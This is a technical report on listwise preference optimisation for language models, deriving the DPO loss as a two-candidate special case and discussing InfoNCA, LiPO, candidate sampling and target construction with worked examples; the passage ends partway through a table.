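# Listwise preference optimisation: training language models on sets of candidate responses, with pairwise DPO as a special case

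## Background: preference data and the DPO loss

Preference optimisation is a stage of training for language models that can already write fluent text and follow instructions. It adjusts the model towards answers that people, or automatic judges standing in for them, prefer to other answers to the same prompt. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) lists it as one of three kinds of training that follow pretraining, along with instruction tuning, where the model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. He writes that preference training mostly shapes style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

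Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) is a method for this stage that learns from pairs of responses, with one in each pair marked better. Listwise preference optimisation methods learn from several responses to one prompt together, and DPO is the two-response case of one of these methods.

### The probability of a response

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, which depends on the prompt and on the text so far. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of these steps:

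π(y|x) = ∏_t π(token t | x, tokens before t)

A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01. Real responses run to hundreds of tokens and the product becomes tiny, so in practice one adds the logarithms of the probabilities instead. One pass of the prompt and response through the network gives all the token probabilities, even if the model didn't write the response, which is why a model can train on text from other models.

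The policy, π_θ, is the model being trained, where θ denotes its adjustable weights. The reference policy, π_ref, is a frozen model, normally a copy of the policy from before preference training.

### Where the comparisons come from

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, two responses, y_w and y_l, and a judgement that y_w is better. The subscripts stand for winning and losing. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) also gives the more common names, chosen and rejected.

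The judgement can come from a person, a reward model (a network that outputs one number for the quality of a response), or a general-purpose language model instructed to act as judge. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) groups all of these as feedback and treats the origin of the responses separately. Responses are on-policy if the current policy wrote them, and off-policy if they come from other models or an earlier version of the same one.

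Raw preference data often contain more than two responses per prompt, because reading a prompt takes time and a labeller who has read it can then judge several answers. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had labellers rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 comparisons, so 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. The team used these comparisons to train a reward model. When they shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the model overfitted within a single pass through the data, since comparisons from one ranking overlap heavily and each response could appear in K−1 separate updates. Keeping all the comparisons from one prompt in the same training step prevented this, and it saved computation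 because each response then needed only one pass through the network. The loss was still an average over pairs.

Such labels are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) is a public dataset that uses GPT-4 in place of human labellers. The team collected 63,967 prompts and sent each to four models drawn at random from a pool of 17, which gave 255,864 responses. GPT-4 then scored every response from 1 to 5 on four aspects: instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. All four responses to a prompt went into one query so that they would be scored by the same standard. The team also collected a single overall rating for each response, with one response per query. Reward models trained on the two kinds of score did about equally well on three benchmarks of human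 preference, but on a fourth, WebGPT, the model trained on aspect scores got 65.2% and the one trained on overall ratings got 62.0%. Cui and colleagues suggest that the finer breakdown or the side-by-side scoring may explain the gap, but the experiment changed both at once, so their effects can't be separated.

A third method needs no new judgements once a reward model exists. In *LiPO*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) sampled eight responses per prompt from the model they were about to train. They used a reward model to compare every pair of responses, then labelled each response with its average probability of winning, a number between 0 and 1. A candidate set is a set of K responses to one prompt that enter the loss together.

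### Softmax, entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

Three responses are enough to illustrate the four standard quantities used in the mathematics. Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0.

**Softmax** turns a list of numbers into probabilities. It raises e to each number and divides by the total:

softmax(r)_i = exp(r_i) / Σ_j exp(r_j)

For rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so p = (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). Rewards of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same p, because adding a constant to every reward multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. The softmax therefore depends only on the differences between rewards. With two items, there is a single difference: exp(a)/(exp(a) + exp(b)) = σ(a − b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function.

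**Entropy** measures how spread out a distribution is:

H(p) = −Σ_i p_i log p_i

This report uses natural logarithms throughout, so the entropy of p is 0.832. The maximum entropy for three items is log 3 = 1.099, when all are equally likely. The minimum is 0, for a one-hot distribution, which puts all the probability on one item, such as (1, 0, 0).

**Cross-entropy** brings in a second distribution q, usually a model's current guess at p:

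H(p, q) = −Σ_i p_i log q_i

For q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) it is 0.901. The **Kullback–Leibler divergence**, or KL divergence, is the part of the cross-entropy that comes from the mismatch between the two:

KL(p‖q) = Σ_i p_i log(p_i/q_i) = H(p, q) − H(p)

KL(p‖q) is therefore 0.901 − 0.832, or about 0.068 when computed from the unrounded values. It is never negative and is 0 only when p and q are identical. The order of p and q matters, so KL is not a distance in the ordinary sense. For the same numbers, KL(q‖p) is 0.078.

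When the target p is fixed, H(p) is constant, so lowering the cross-entropy lowers KL(p‖q) by the same amount. For the one-hot target (1, 0, 0), H(p) is zero, so the cross-entropy and the KL divergence both equal −log 0.5 = 0.693.

### From a reward to the DPO loss

Most preference training assumes that each response has a hidden reward r(x, y) and that judgements reflect it imperfectly. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper in statistics, makes this exact for two items:

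P(y_1 preferred to y_2 | x) = exp(r(x, y_1)) / (exp(r(x, y_1)) + exp(r(x, y_2))) = σ(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2))

A response with a reward one point higher than its rival's wins 73% of the time, and two points higher, 88%.

Given a reward, what should the policy do with it? Simply maximising the reward is risky. A learned reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it saw in training, and the policy could also collapse onto one high-scoring answer. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

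maximise over π: E_{y∼π}( r(x, y) ) − β KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

E_{y∼π} is the average over responses that π writes, and β is a positive constant that sets how strongly the objective penalises π for moving away from the reference model. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a reward model and then optimises this objective by sampling responses and scoring them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that the objective has an exact solution.

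To find it, write the KL term out as an average over y∼π and divide everything by −β. Maximising becomes minimising:

minimise over π: E_{y∼π}( log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x, y)/β )

The reward term fits inside the logarithm, since r/β = log exp(r/β). The policy π then stands over π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β), which would be a probability distribution except that it does not sum to 1. Call its sum over all possible responses Z(x), and divide by it:

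π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

We now minimise KL(π‖π_r) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π, and the first reaches its minimum of 0 when π = π_r. The optimal policy is therefore π_r, which is the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward.

In a toy case with three possible responses, the reference probabilities are (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and the rewards are again (2, 1, 0). With β = 1, the optimal policy is (0.529, 0.292, 0.179), so the least likely response becomes the most likely. With β = 10, the optimal policy is (0.227, 0.308, 0.465), so the probabilities hardly change.

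The trouble is Z(x). For a real model it is a sum over every text the model could possibly write, and estimating it is expensive. Rafailov and colleagues get round this by solving the equation for the reward instead. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives:

r(x, y) = β log( π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Any reward can therefore take the form of a comparison between its own optimal policy and the reference policy, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Now put this into the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain β log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it:

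r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β log( π_r(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π_r(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) )

Everything left on the right is computable. The last step is to replace the unknown π_r with the policy in training, π_θ, and choose θ to make the recorded judgements as probable as possible. Write the score of a response as

s(y) = β log( π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) )

and the DPO loss for one pair is

L_DPO = −log σ( s(y_w) − s(y_l) )

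which training averages over the dataset. The score also goes by the name implicit reward, because it plays the part of r without any separate reward model. The difference between two scores is the margin.

At the start of training, π_θ equals π_ref, so both scores are 0 and the loss is log 2 ≈ 0.693 for any pair of responses. If β = 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 and lowers that of the rejected one by 5, the scores become 0.5 and −0.5. The margin is then 1 and the loss is about 0.313.

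DPO was attractive because it is ordinary supervised training, with no sampling during training. In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, it was also competitive with reinforcement learning. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries of Reddit posts over human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for the reinforcement-learning baseline.

The derivation relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption that each response has a single hidden score. Such a model cannot represent a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) gives examples of cyclic preferences within UltraFeedback. Moving from pairs to longer lists does not remove this limit if each response still has a single score.

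### Four responses, and a loss for two

Z(x) also cancels when there are more than two responses. Rafailov and colleagues show this in an appendix to their paper, where they derive a second version of the loss from the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings of any length. But they ran no experiments with this version, as Liu and colleagues point out in the LiPO paper, and the pairwise loss is the one that became widely used.

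Datasets then had to be converted to pairs to fit the DPO loss. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) set the pattern with *Zephyr*, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. From UltraFeedback's four responses per prompt, they took the one with the highest mean score as chosen and picked one of the other three at random as rejected. They preferred a random choice to the worst response because it gave more variety and a harder task. The other two responses were left out of the training pairs, as were the scores, so a response that won narrowly and one that won by three points are treated the same in training. This version of the dataset, with 61,100 training pairs, is still used, for example in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026).

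*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compares rules for choosing which two responses to keep, using UltraFeedback's prompts and responses from its own pool of models. Picking pairs as UltraFeedback does gave chosen responses a mean score of 4.75 and rejected ones 3.81. A rule named MaxMin gave 4.93 and 1.61, so the chosen responses were only slightly better, but the gap between chosen and rejected more than tripled. The paper argues that good chosen responses are not enough if the rejected ones are also strong, because the comparison then carries little signal.

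One can avoid the choice by generating only two responses. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) does this for its on-policy data and uses a preference model, PairRM, to pick the winner. But a developer who already has a reward model can score eight responses almost as easily as two, and eight responses contain 28 possible pairs. The developer then has to decide how to use four or eight scored responses when DPO takes two.

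## Writing the listwise loss and recovering DPO from it

A developer with K scored responses to a prompt can use them all at once by treating them as a single multiple-choice question. The rewards give a target distribution over the responses, the policy's scores give another, and the loss is the cross-entropy between the two. Chen, He and colleagues (2024) use a loss of this form in InfoNCA (*Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*), as do Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) in λ-DPO (*Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing*), though the two methods build their targets differently.

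### The loss

Each candidate y_i has the same score as in DPO, s_i = β log(π_θ(y_i|x)/π_ref(y_i|x)). The softmax of the K scores is the model distribution over the set:

P_θ,i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

P_θ measures how the policy has changed relative to the reference policy. At the start of training every score is 0, so P_θ gives each of four candidates a probability of 0.25, even if the reference policy is a million times more likely to write one of them than another. When β is small, P_θ also changes little as the policy changes. With β = 0.1, a policy that doubles the probability of one candidate and leaves the other three unchanged raises that candidate's probability under P_θ from 0.25 to only 0.263.

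For a target distribution p*, the listwise loss on one prompt is

L = −Σ_i p*_i log P_θ,i

and training averages it over prompts. The code is short. In simplified form, the version that Chen and colleagues publish comes to three lines, where each variable holds K numbers:

```
target = softmax(rewards / alpha)
scores = beta * (logp_policy - logp_reference)
loss   = -sum(target * log_softmax(scores))
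```

The normalising constant Z(x) drops out for any K, as it does in DPO. It adds the same term, β log Z(x), to every score, and a softmax doesn't change when all its inputs shift by the same amount. Sun and colleagues define Z(x) in their appendix as a sum over the candidates, while the DPO derivation sums over all possible texts. Their result still holds, because any term that is equal for all candidates cancels.

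Because of this cancellation, the loss also stays the same when every score shifts by the same amount. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt produce the same optimal policy and the same preference probabilities under both the Plackett–Luce and Bradley–Terry models. Such a shift is therefore harmless in a reward, but it can be a problem in a policy. If all four candidates became ten times less likely, the loss would not change, and the lost probability would go to texts outside the set. Chen and colleagues designed a companion loss, NCA, to address this.

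### The gradient

Since log P_θ,i = s_i − log Σ_j exp(s_j) and the target sums to 1, the loss simplifies to

L = −Σ_i p*_i s_i + log Σ_j exp(s_j)

The derivative of the last term with respect to s_i is exp(s_i)/Σ_j exp(s_j), which is P_θ,i. So the derivative of the loss with respect to s_i is P_θ,i − p*_i. The reference policy is frozen, so s_i depends on θ only through β log π_θ(y_i|x), and the chain rule gives

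∇L = Σ_i β(P_θ,i − p*_i) ∇ log π_θ(y_i|x)

Gradient descent pushes a candidate's log-probability up when its target probability exceeds its probability under the model distribution, and down when the target is lower.

Sun and colleagues mistakenly omit β from this gradient. Their scores contain β, so at their setting of β = 0.1 the printed gradient is ten times too large. Their appendix also uses the identity ∇P_θ,i = P_θ,i ∇ log π_θ(y_i|x), which ignores the shared denominator. Taken literally, that step would give −Σ_i p*_i ∇ log π_θ(y_i|x), without the P_θ,i term that their final formula correctly includes. Training software normally computes gradients from the loss itself, so these errors may not have affected their experiments.

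Qu, Wang and colleagues (*Listwise Policy Optimization*, 2026) derive the coefficient P_θ,i − p*_i for a reinforcement-learning method. Their gradient also has no β, but here that is correct because their scores are plain log-ratios. They point out that the coefficients are bounded, because each is a difference between two probabilities, and that they sum to zero, because both distributions sum to 1. The coefficients also approach zero as P_θ approaches the target. In the notation used in this report, each coefficient lies between −β and β.

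A simpler way to use rewards is to imitate every candidate in proportion to its target probability, using the loss −Σ_i p*_i log π_θ(y_i|x). The coefficient on each candidate's log-probability is −p*_i, so this loss pushes up the log-probability of every candidate, including the worst, and the pushes never fade however well the policy has learned. Under the listwise loss, an upward push on one candidate always comes with a downward push on at least one other in the set.

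The coefficients sum to zero, but the resulting changes in log-probability need not, because the vectors ∇ log π_θ(y_i|x) have different lengths and overlap when responses share wording.

### Two candidates and a one-hot target

Now let K = 2, with candidates y_w and y_l, and put all the target's weight on y_w. The y_l term has weight 0 and disappears:

L = −log( exp(s_w) / (exp(s_w) + exp(s_l)) ) = −log σ(s_w − s_l)

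This is the DPO loss exactly, with no approximation.

The gradients agree as well. The coefficient on y_w is β(P_θ,w − 1) = −βP_θ,l and the coefficient on y_l is +βP_θ,l, where P_θ,l = σ(s_l − s_w). Rafailov and colleagues derive the same expression, including the factor β. They interpret σ(s_l − s_w) as a weight that grows when the implicit reward ranks the pair in the wrong order, and they found that removing this weight from the loss could make the model degenerate. In listwise terms, the weight is the probability that P_θ assigns to the rejected response.

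The reduction needs both conditions. With two candidates and a soft target (q, 1 − q), the loss is

L = −q log σ(s_w − s_l) − (1 − q) log σ(s_l − s_w)

*Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) writes DPO in this form, with a label Y that is 0 or 1 in place of q. If q is strictly between 0 and 1, the loss and its optimum are different. For example, Qu and colleagues consider rewards of 1 and 0, which give q = σ(1) = 0.73 at a temperature of 1.

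With four candidates and a one-hot target on A, on the other hand, the loss is

L = log( 1 + exp(s_B − s_A) + exp(s_C − s_A) + exp(s_D − s_A) )

The listwise loss differs from the sum of the three DPO losses that pair A with each rival. That sum is the logarithm of the product of three factors 1 + exp(s_j − s_A), one for each rival j. Expanding the product gives the expression above plus further positive terms. When all scores are 0, the listwise loss is log 4 ≈ 1.386 and the three DPO losses sum to 3 log 2 ≈ 2.079.

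### A worked example with four candidates

Suppose a prompt has candidates A, B, C and D with rewards 2, 1.5, 0 and −1. A and B are good, C is mediocre and D is poor. At a target temperature of α = 1, the target distribution softmax(r/α) is about (0.56, 0.34, 0.08, 0.03).

At the start P_θ is 0.25 for each candidate, so the loss is log 4 = 1.386 whatever the target. The loss is lowest when P_θ matches the target, where it equals the target's entropy, here 0.987. Only the KL divergence reaches 0 at that point, although Chen and colleagues write that the loss does.

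The table gives the push that the first gradient step applies to each candidate's log-probability, in multiples of β. Positive numbers are pushes upwards.

| Loss | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listwise, soft target (α = 1) | +0.31 | +0.09 | −0.17 | −0.22 |
| Listwise, one-hot target on A | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| DPO on A and D | +0.50 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| DPO on A and a random rival, on average | +0.50 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
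| Soft pairwise loss, mean of all six pairs | +0.16 | +0.10 | −0.08 | −0.18 |

The difference is clearest for B. The soft target pushes B up, though less than it pushes up A. The one-hot target pushes B down exactly as hard as D, even though B's reward is only half a point below the best. DPO on A and D doesn't push B or C in either direction.

Giving a candidate a target of zero is therefore different from leaving it out of the set. Sun and colleagues describe pairwise DPO as a degenerate listwise objective whose target has zero entropy, and conclude that it is insensitive to the quality of the other candidates. It is insensitive because those candidates are left out. If they stay in the set with a target of zero, training pushes all of them down.

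The fourth row matches how Zephyr's developers chose their pairs. Its first gradient, averaged over the three possible rivals, is exactly two thirds of the gradient for the one-hot target on A. So adding B, C and D to the loss with a hard label leaves the average direction of the first step unchanged and removes the randomness of picking a rival. Later steps differ because the rivals' scores diverge.

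B goes up at first if its target probability is above 1/K, the value of P_θ for every candidate at the start. In this example, 1/K is 0.25, and B's target probability is above that when α is greater than about 0.46.

### InfoNCA: finding the candidate from the optimal policy

So far, the softmax of the rewards has been one of many possible targets. Chen and colleagues derive it from a guessing problem. Let π* be the optimal policy for the KL-regularised objective with penalty constant α, so that π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/α)/Z(x). We draw one response from π* and K − 1 from π_ref, then shuffle them. The problem is to find the probability that candidate i came from π*, given the K responses and their rewards.

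If it did, the probability of drawing this whole set is

π*(y_i|x) ∏_{j≠i} π_ref(y_j|x) = ( π*(y_i|x)/π_ref(y_i|x) ) ∏_j π_ref(y_j|x)

Every position was equally likely beforehand, so Bayes' rule just divides this expression by its sum over all the candidates. The product on the right is the same for all of them and cancels. What remains is the ratio π*/π_ref, which equals exp(r_i/α)/Z(x), and then Z(x) cancels too:

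P(candidate i came from π*) = exp(r_i/α) / Σ_j exp(r_j/α)

This is the target distribution. (The formula in the paper's main text omits the α, but the appendix includes it.) In the worked example, A is the draw from the optimal policy with probability 0.56 and D with probability 0.03. The scores of the policy in training give a second estimate of these probabilities, P_θ, and the loss is the cross-entropy between the target distribution and P_θ. The loss's name comes from InfoNCE, an older loss for learning representations of images and text, which also trains a model to pick the right item out of a group.

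The exact objective in this derivation differs slightly from the loss that Chen and colleagues use. It averages over sets drawn from the reference policy and weights candidate i by exp(r_i/α)/Z(x), where Z(x) is now the average of exp(r/α) over everything the reference policy might write. In practice they estimate Z(x) from the K candidates in the set, and they suggest that K matters because more candidates make this estimate more accurate. But for a given set, the exact weights are the softmax target multiplied by a common factor, so a poor estimate of Z(x) changes how much the set counts in training but not its target. Taking candidates from other models, as in UltraFeedback, changes which responses the policy learns about but also leaves the target for a given set unchanged.

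DPO is again a limiting case. As α approaches 0, softmax(r/α) puts all its weight on the candidate with the highest reward, and with K = 2 the loss becomes −log σ(s_w − s_l). This holds only if the two rewards differ. If they are equal, the target stays at (0.5, 0.5) for every α, whereas DPO requires one response to be labelled the winner.

### The optimum, and the product αβ

The listwise loss is at its minimum on a set when P_θ equals the target. Two softmaxes are equal when their inputs differ by a constant, so for every candidate

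s_i = r_i/α + c

Assume that the policy is flexible enough to satisfy this on every set, and that the sets overlap enough to link all the responses to a prompt, so that c depends on the prompt alone. Then writing out the score gives β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = r(x, y)/α + c(x), and solving for the policy gives

π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/(αβ) )

This is also the solution of the KL-regularised objective with penalty constant αβ, so α and β affect the ideal optimum only through their product.

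Chen and colleagues state the optimum as π_ref exp(r/α), with no β. Their theorem defines the policy by π_θ ∝ π_ref exp(r_θ), which amounts to setting β = 1. Their actual loss uses r_θ = β log(π_θ/π_ref), so its optimum should include β in the exponent.

Training itself depends on α and β separately. In the worked example, α = 1 with β = 0.1 and α = 0.1 with β = 1 have the same ideal optimum because their products are equal. In both cases the log-probability of A must rise by 30 relative to that of D, since the rewards differ by 3 and 3/0.1 = 30. But with α = 0.1 the target is about (0.993, 0.007, 0.000, 0.000), and the first step pushes B down with a force of 0.24, whereas with α = 1 the first step pushes B up with a force of 0.009. If training stops early, one run can therefore have made B more likely and the other less likely.

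Training usually stops well short of the optimum. Chen and colleagues set both α and β to 0.01 by default, and the ratings in their data run from 0 to 10. If the ratings enter the loss unscaled, a one-point difference in rating requires a change of 10,000 in relative log-probability, which a single pass through the data will not produce.

### Why pairs and lists share an optimum

A developer could keep all the reward information and still train on pairs. For each pair of candidates, the Bradley–Terry model turns the rewards into a soft label, q_ij = σ((r_i − r_j)/α), and the loss is the two-candidate cross-entropy given earlier. This loss is lowest when s_i − s_j = (r_i − r_j)/α. If this holds for every pair, s_i = r_i/α + c, which is the listwise optimum.

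The listwise target and the soft pair labels agree because a softmax restricted to two items is a Bradley–Terry model. In the worked example, A and B have target probabilities of 0.558 and 0.339. A's share of the two is 0.558/(0.558 + 0.339) = 0.622, which equals σ(2 − 1.5). The same holds for the other five pairs, so the six soft pair labels already determine the listwise target.

Chen and colleagues also trained DPO on all six pairs from each set of four responses. They explained its weaker results by saying that InfoNCA is guaranteed to converge to the optimal policy, while combinations of pairs are not. But the hard labels remove the guarantee, since with a label of 1 on every pair, larger margins always lower the loss. Soft labels on the same six pairs would restore it. Hard labels are also enough if they are random, as when different people judge the same pair and A beats B in 62% of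 judgements, because they then average to the soft label.

If the listwise loss and pairwise DPO have the same ideal optimum, any advantage of the listwise loss has to come from finite data, optimisation, or an incorrect preference model.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) analyses the first of these. It assumes that people rank K responses according to a Plackett–Luce model whose reward is linear in known features. One estimator maximises the likelihood of the whole ranking, a kind of loss that Lambert notes was used for the early Starling models. The other splits each ranking into all its pairs and treats them as separate comparisons. Both estimators converge to the true reward as the number of rankings grows, and the whole-ranking estimator has the smaller variance when there are enough rankings. For a finite number of rankings,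 however, the paper's error bound is worse for whole rankings by a factor of K⁴ under the square root, which it attributes to a loose proof. The theory therefore supports using whole rankings when there is enough data, but doesn't show how large the benefit is at realistic dataset sizes. It is also less relevant to targets computed from a reward model's scores, where no random ranking adds noise to the labels.

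The effect of optimisation is visible in the last row of the table. Relative to A, the soft pairwise loss pushes B up more than twice as hard as the listwise loss does, although both lead to the same place. The losses also differ in which mistakes they penalise, and this matters because a real policy uses one set of weights for every prompt and can't match every target. Near the optimum, a small error e_ij in the margin between candidates i and j adds about

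- ½ p*_i p*_j e_ij² to the listwise loss
- ½ q_ij(1 − q_ij) e_ij² to the soft pairwise loss

summed over all pairs. For the margin between A and B, the listwise factor p*_i p*_j is 0.189, and for the margin between C and D it is 0.002, about 90 times smaller. The pairwise factors are 0.235 and 0.197. So the listwise loss mostly rewards getting the top of the list right, while the pairwise loss cares almost as much about the order of two bad answers. Which of these is better depends on whether the policy is ever likely to write anything like C or D.

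The softmax preference model is wrong when the set contains near-duplicates, because it assumes that the odds between two candidates don't depend on what else is in the set. Suppose people prefer a good answer to a poor one 90% of the time, and a labeller picks the best of three responses, two of which are almost identical good answers. The picks will split about 45%, 45% and 10%. Fitting a listwise loss to these picks gives each good answer a probability of 0.45/0.55, or 82%, of beating the poor one, whereas fitting a pairwise loss to direct comparisons gives 90%. The two losses therefore have different optima, and the listwise one is less accurate here. Targets computed from separate rewards avoid this error, because each duplicate keeps its own reward and its odds against the poor answer stay the same.

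## Choosing the candidates and turning labels into a target distribution

Training with the listwise loss requires a set of candidate responses for each prompt and a target distribution over that set. The developer samples the responses, labels them, and converts the labels into probabilities. Choices at each step change what the policy learns, even if the loss stays the same.

### Sampling the candidates

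Recent training recipes mostly sample the candidates from the model to be trained. For LiPO, Liu and colleagues sampled their eight responses at temperature 0.7, choosing each token from the 40 most likely. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), from a Japanese project that develops open language models, describes four samples per prompt at temperature 1.0, with each token drawn from the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. Sampling temperature, which is separate from the target temperature α, rescales the model's token probabilities. Low values favour the most likely tokens, which makes the candidates more alike.

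The policy learns little from candidates that are too alike. If they all get the same reward, the softmax target is uniform. P_θ is also uniform at the start of training, so the first gradient is zero. Later, the loss pulls the candidates' scores back together whenever training on other prompts has separated them. This is right if the candidates are equally good, but harmful if the labels are too coarse to show a difference. In its DPO experiments, *BEACON* (2025) drops any prompt whose samples all get the same score.

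UltraFeedback gets varied responses by using four different models for each prompt, but the policy being trained may be very unlikely to generate some of them.

More samples widen the range of quality, with diminishing returns. If the rewards for one prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected gap between the best and worst sample is 2.1σ for four samples, 2.3σ for five, 2.8σ for eight and 3.5σ for sixteen. Going from four to sixteen takes four times as much sampling compute and widens the gap by about 70%. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) cites two earlier studies for the finding that five samples per prompt are enough for significant gains, which is consistent with these diminishing returns.

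DPO trains on two responses, however many the developer samples. In listwise training every extra candidate enters the loss, and Chen and colleagues tested what this adds. They always kept UltraFeedback's top-rated response and varied the number of weaker ones beside it, using the same hyperparameters throughout. The average over their two losses (InfoNCA and NCA) and two benchmarks rose from 81.9 with two candidates to 82.4 with three and 83.5 with four. Individual scores rose less steadily. InfoNCA's score on AlpacaEval fell from 90.7 to 90.2 with three candidates, then rose to 92.4 with four. The test stops at four candidates, so it doesn't show whether eight or sixteen would improve the scores further.

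### Keeping only some of the samples

For DPO, these recent recipes usually keep the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses, which is the MaxMin rule from *ActiveUltraFeedback*. The LLM-jp team applies it to four samples, with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as the judge. *BEACON* applies it to 16 samples from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and compares this with a Bayesian stopping rule that determines how many samples each prompt needs. The average number needed tends to fall in later rounds of training.

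The rule needs extra steps to handle ties and differences in length. Judges often give several responses the same score, so the LLM-jp team picks one of the tied best at random and up to two of the tied worst. A softmax target needs no random choice because it gives tied candidates equal probability. The team also discards any pair in which one response has more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other, so that the model doesn't learn to prefer a particular length. Applying this filter to every pair in a set of eight would be much stricter, because the longest response could then have at most 1.5 times as many tokens as the shortest.

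A more basic problem is that when scores are noisy, the highest and lowest scores are partly due to error. Suppose the errors vary as much as the true quality does, and both follow normal distributions. Then, on average, half of the gap between the top and bottom scores is error. Sampling more responses widens both the difference in true quality and the part of the gap due to error.

*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) tests which positions in the reward distribution the two responses should come from. For each prompt, the team computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the rewards, then picks seven responses: the lowest, the highest, and those closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. Seven responses make 21 pairs, and the team trains one DPO policy for each kind of pair. The same seven responses would also make a sensible candidate set for a listwise loss, because they cover the whole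 range of quality, but picking them this way requires many samples per prompt. With 16 samples, the expected minimum is only about 1.8σ below the mean, so the response closest to μ − 2σ will usually be the minimum. It takes about 30 samples for the expected minimum to be more than 2σ below the mean.

### Labels: rewards, ranks and win probabilities

A scalar reward is the easiest informative label to collect. It takes one call to a reward model per candidate and shows how far apart the candidates are in quality.

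Ranks keep the order of the responses but discard the size of the gaps between their labels. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two sets of labels, (0.99, 0.50, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.50, 0.49). The first set describes a good, a middling and a bad response, and the second describes three nearly equal ones, but both produce the same ranking.

LiPO's own labels start from pairwise win probabilities. An 11-billion-parameter reward model reads two responses together and estimates the probability that the first is better. Running it on every pair gives a K × K matrix Ψ, and the label of candidate k is the average of its row:

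ψ_k = (1/K) Σ_j Ψ_kj

Human rankings fit the same scheme, with 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a candidate against itself. Liu and colleagues applied this to OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations with ranked replies, where each set of three gets labels of 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6. The disadvantage is that the number of comparisons grows with the square of K. Eight candidates need 28 comparisons even if the model judges each pair only once, whereas scoring each candidate separately would need eight calls.

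An average win probability also depends on the other candidates in the set. Suppose A beats both B and C 55% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time. The labels of A and B are then 0.53 and 0.63, so B ranks first even though A beats it more often than not. Without C, the labels would be 0.525 and 0.475, and A would rank first.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse this dependence in theory. (They are a different team from InfoNCA's.) They study Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that uses a squared error in place of the logistic function. Its optimal policy is

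π*(y_i) ∝ π_ref(y_i) exp(c w_i)

where w_i is the average probability that response i beats a response drawn from the sampling distribution, and c is a constant. LiPO's label ψ_k is essentially an estimate of w_k from eight samples, so the results about w_i are informative about LiPO's labels too.

They prove that when one response beats each of the others head to head, no fixed sampling distribution makes IPO rank it first in every case. For any particular set of preferences with such a response, some sampling distribution makes IPO rank it first, and their construction gives more weight to the better responses. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, IPO orders the responses correctly under any sampling distribution.

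The size of the gaps still depends on sampling, even under Bradley–Terry. In the running example, candidates A, B, C and D have rewards of 2, 1.5, 0 and −1. The gap between the labels of A and B is 0.084 when the set contains all four candidates, and 0.122 when it contains only A and B. A and B both beat C and D most of the time, so comparisons with C and D separate A from B only slightly. Chen, He and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain conditions, shifting the samples towards better responses makes the optimal policy more concentrated on the best ones. When each round's policy also supplies the next round's samples, this effect can compound until the policy collapses onto a few responses. With cyclic preferences, the policy can oscillate instead. They find similar dynamics for DPO.

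Softmax targets computed from separate rewards don't have this problem, since the odds between two candidates stay the same whatever else is in the set.

### Converting labels into probabilities

The table shows targets for the running example under several conversions. The last two rows divide LiPO's labels by their sum, as Liu and colleagues do when they test the listwise cross-entropy. The first of the two takes its win probabilities from the Bradley–Terry model, and the second uses only the ranking.

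| Conversion | A | B | C | D | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
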